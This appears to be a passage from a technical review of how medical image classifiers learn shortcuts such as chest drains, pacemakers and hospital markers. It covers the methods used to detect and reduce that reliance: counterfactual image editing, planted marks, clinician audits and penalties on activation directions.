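| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
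| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The effects match the training sets, as expected, but the 0.04 for removing a drain is surprisingly small. The fall in AUC from 0.98 to 0.65 shows that this classifier had learned to use drains, so removing them should have had a larger effect. The edits probably left many drains partly visible, since they changed the device classifier's confidence by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains. A small change in score can therefore mean either that the classifier ignores the feature or that the edit failed.

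In the balanced pacemaker classifier, the average signed change was almost zero, but the average absolute change was 0.12. The absolute change may be a side effect of the editing, or it may reflect real reliance that differs in direction between patients. Either way, a researcher needs a comparable figure from an unbiased classifier to interpret the 75% classifier's absolute change of 0.15.

### Removing the disease and keeping the drain

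The opposite edit tests whether the shortcut alone is enough for the classifier to make its prediction. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) took X-rays that showed both a pneumothorax and a drain and removed only the pneumothorax. Their test set had only 16 real images with a drain but no pneumothorax, and editing gave them 628.

Their first difficulty was that the editor had learned the same association as the classifiers. An existing method called LANCE, which edits from a text instruction alone, removed the drain along with the pneumothorax. RadEdit therefore uses two masks. The text instruction applies only inside the "edit" mask, drawn around the pneumothorax. After every step, the program restores the area inside the "keep" mask, drawn around the drain:

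$$x_{t-1}\leftarrow M_{\text{keep}}\cdot\hat x_{t-1}+(1-M_{\text{keep}})\cdot x_{t-1}$$

Here x̂ is the original X-ray with a matching amount of noise. The diffusion model may adjust the area outside both masks so that the edit leaves no visible border.

They did the same for COVID-19, using 2,774 edited X-rays, and tested two classifiers for each disease. Every edited image is free of the disease, so the correct answer is always "negative".

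| Disease | Training of the classifier | Accuracy, usual test images | Accuracy, disease edited out |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | positives and negatives from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | both from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | drains almost always accompany the disease | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | other images, also trained to outline the pneumothorax and the drain | 93.7% | 81.7% |

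The second and fourth rows are controls. If the edits had left obvious traces of disease or strange artefacts, the classifiers in those rows should have failed too. They did not, so the weaker pneumothorax classifier was probably responding to the drain, or to something else that the edit left in place.

The classifier may still use the lung despite this result. A classifier that predicts a collapsed lung whenever it detects either a drain or a collapse would also get every one of these edited images wrong. To rule out that possibility, the researchers would also have to test images with the drain removed and the lung left collapsed.

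### Checking the editor

The main objection to generated counterfactuals is that they can change more than the intended feature, as happened with LANCE. A generator learns from hospital images in which drains, bedside X-rays and severe disease occur together, so an instruction to change one may change the others. If the classifier's score then changes, the researcher can't tell which difference in the image caused it.

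In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) check their image generator in three ways. It should return the original image when no change is requested, and also when a feature is changed and then changed back. Separate classifiers should detect a change in the chosen feature but not in the others.

When the generator changed the direction of the X-ray beam, separate classifiers recognised the new direction in 99.6% of images and the patient's original sex in 94.8%, but matched the original label for effusion in only 72.6%. Some of that shortfall may come from errors by the checking classifier, which was also trained on hospital images. In a dataset with labels for medical devices, edits to add or remove a device succeeded 72.9% of the time.

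Xing and colleagues then trained ten effusion classifiers, strengthening an artificial link between effusion and beam direction from one to the next. Changing the beam direction flipped 11% of predictions for the classifier with no artificial link and 47% for the one with the strongest link. On real images, all ten classifiers had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.84, which didn't reveal the problem. The generator's side effects could account for much of the 11%, but they can't easily account for the rise to 47%, because the same generator edited the images for every classifier.

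Editing one feature also requires choosing which others to hold fixed. Because sicker patients are more often X-rayed from the front, an effusion can affect the direction of the beam. Testing reliance on the effusion requires holding that direction fixed, but it should be allowed to change when the goal is to see how a patient's X-ray would have looked with a larger effusion. Xing and colleagues' method can do both, but only for recorded factors. It assumes that no unrecorded factor links the recorded ones to the image, and they concede that real data probably violate this assumption.

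The classifier that guides an edit can also make mistakes. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals* reports that most of its failures happened when the guiding classifier's prediction changed before the feature had visibly changed, after which the classifier stopped guiding the edit. The researchers reduced a different problem, shared bias, by training the device classifier only on diseased patients, so that it couldn't use the disease to predict the device.

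An edited image can look realistic even if more than the intended feature changed. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated retinal images from real ones. To notice an unintended change, they would need to compare each image with its original.

### Planting a shortcut

Nobody knows in advance which features a real classifier relies on, so a surprising test result could be a discovery or a mistake. Researchers avoid this problem by adding a mark or a noise pattern to the training images. They then know that the classifier could have learned to use it, and they can remove it perfectly without a generator.

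In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) gave each of five chest conditions its own symbol. They stamped symbols on 90% of the training X-rays. In 90% of the stamped X-rays, the symbols matched the patient's conditions. In the other 10%, they were the symbols for the conditions the patient didn't have. Palepu and Beam trained one network on the labels alone and another to match X-rays with their written reports, then trained both further on a small set of X-rays without symbols.

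| Network | Marks in first training set? | AUC, no marks | AUC, marks on diseased patients | AUC, marks on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | no | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Labels only | yes | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Images and reports | yes | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

Moving the marks took the second network from nearly perfect to nearly always wrong. Before the further training, its AUC on unmarked X-rays had been 0.872, slightly above the 0.866 of the network that had never seen a mark, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the shortcut. The further training hardly reduced its reliance on the marks, perhaps because training on unmarked X-rays doesn't penalize a network for responding to marks. The network trained on reports relied on the marks less, but Palepu and Beam point out that it still failed almost half the time when the marks were misleading.

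A planted pattern can also be diffuse, such as faint noise over the whole image. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, 2025) attached probes to successive layers of a network and found that diffuse and localised shortcuts showed up differently across the layers. They therefore trained the network to match, at several depths, the outputs of a second network that had learned from a small set of images without the shortcut. This reduced shortcut learning more than matching the final output alone.

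An image-editing method that restores everything outside a small area works for removing a pacemaker, but not for removing a pattern spread across the image, because it would restore the pattern outside that area.

Planted shortcuts are usually stronger than natural ones. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) used a natural association between sex and effusion and an artificial one in retinal scans. They found that reliance on the shortcut depended on how strong the association was in the training data. As with OSCAR, a test that works on planted shortcuts may miss weaker natural ones.

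### Asking doctors what changed

All of these edits require the researcher to start with a feature the classifier might rely on. To find one, the researcher can let a generator change an image in any way and ask a person to describe the difference.

DeGrave trained a pair of networks to turn COVID-negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and back. The networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also changed the laterality markers and the brightness of the image borders. Because they had learned from the two sets of images and not from the classifiers, these changes showed only which differences a classifier could use. The classifiers reliably gave the transformed images the new label, which suggests that they did use at least some of these differences. The evidence that they used the markers in particular comes from swapping the markers.

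A later audit covered five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions, including two from smartphone apps. Generative models altered each photograph so that a classifier would rate it more benign or more malignant. Two dermatologists, working separately and without knowing which version was which, described the differences across thousands of images. They named some features that dermatologists use, such as the lesion's pigment pattern, and others that look undesirable, such as the photograph's colour balance and the texture of the surrounding skin.

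Some features in the second group may be more relevant than they seem. Skin texture, for example, can reflect age and sun damage, which affect the risk of melanoma. The images also changed in several ways at once. If the more malignant version has both a patchier lesion and pinker skin, the dermatologists will correctly report both, although only one may have changed the score. Their descriptions are best treated as a list of features to edit separately. As with *RadDiff*, they will miss differences that nobody can name.

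### Editing the activations

A researcher can also change the network's activations and run the remaining layers, instead of drawing a new image. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification Through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect Parkinson's disease from the brain scans of 835 people at nine sites. When they used a causal generative model to remove information about the site from the second-to-last layer, the AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Removing information about sex changed it by only 0.004.

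The first result is good evidence that the classifier used the site, provided that the edit didn't also remove signs of Parkinson's that happened to vary between sites. The second is weaker evidence for Vigneshwaran and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier didn't use sex. The AUC measures accuracy, and the green-dot experiment in *DDxBasis* showed that a classifier can rely on a feature that doesn't make it more accurate. Removing sex could raise some patients' scores and lower others' with little effect on the AUC. The average size of the change in patients' scores would show whether the classifier used sex.

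In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues, in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, went a step further and used internal features to change what a classifier relies on. They began with 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did. The labels therefore gave the classifier no reason to prefer the lung. The steps were:

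1. Use a sparse autoencoder to break a fixed image network's activations into 12,288 features.
2. Keep the 120 that best separate patients with and without pneumothorax.
3. Ask a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to describe each one and score from 0 to 10 how spurious it is.
4. Use the highest-scoring features to sort images into those with and without the suspected cues, and find the direction v in which the average activations differ.
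5. Train the final layer with a penalty for responding to changes in that direction.

With h for the activations and s for the raw output, the new loss is

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[(\nabla s(h)\cdot v)^2\big]$$

For a linear final layer with weights w, the penalty is λ(w·v)², which pushes w towards being perpendicular to the direction v. Penalising several directions at once gave the best results.

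The choice of v matters. In the earlier two-activation example, the best probe for the scanner missed the scanner's effect on h₁, but the difference in average activations would include it. In Fel and colleagues' experiment with bird photographs, penalising the difference-in-averages direction gave about 90% accuracy on the worst-performing group of images, compared with about 80% for a probe's direction.

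The language model identified drains, heart-monitor leads, text and image borders. With ordinary training, the classifier was 33.3% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. With training on balanced data, it was 56.0% accurate. Some versions of the new method matched or slightly exceeded the balanced result.

That is a real shift, but 56% is not much better than chance, and each combination had only 25 test patients. The method also depended on knowing which X-rays showed drains. The language model never saw a drain label, but half of the 600 X-rays used to find the direction had drains and half didn't, and the researchers chose the settings by accuracy on a validation set grouped by drain. A hospital that didn't already suspect drains would have neither the balanced X-rays nor the grouped validation set.

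The image network was fixed in this experiment, so it couldn't adapt to the penalty. When Fel and colleagues let the whole network train on the bird photographs, where the background was the shortcut, it sometimes began to encode the background in a new direction that the penalty didn't cover. Recomputing the penalized direction every 100 steps largely prevented this. Another method, which equalizes the average activations for the two backgrounds, made the background hard for a new linear probe to detect at one layer (AUC 0.59) but didn't erase it. A non-linear probe on the same layer still scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again two layers later.
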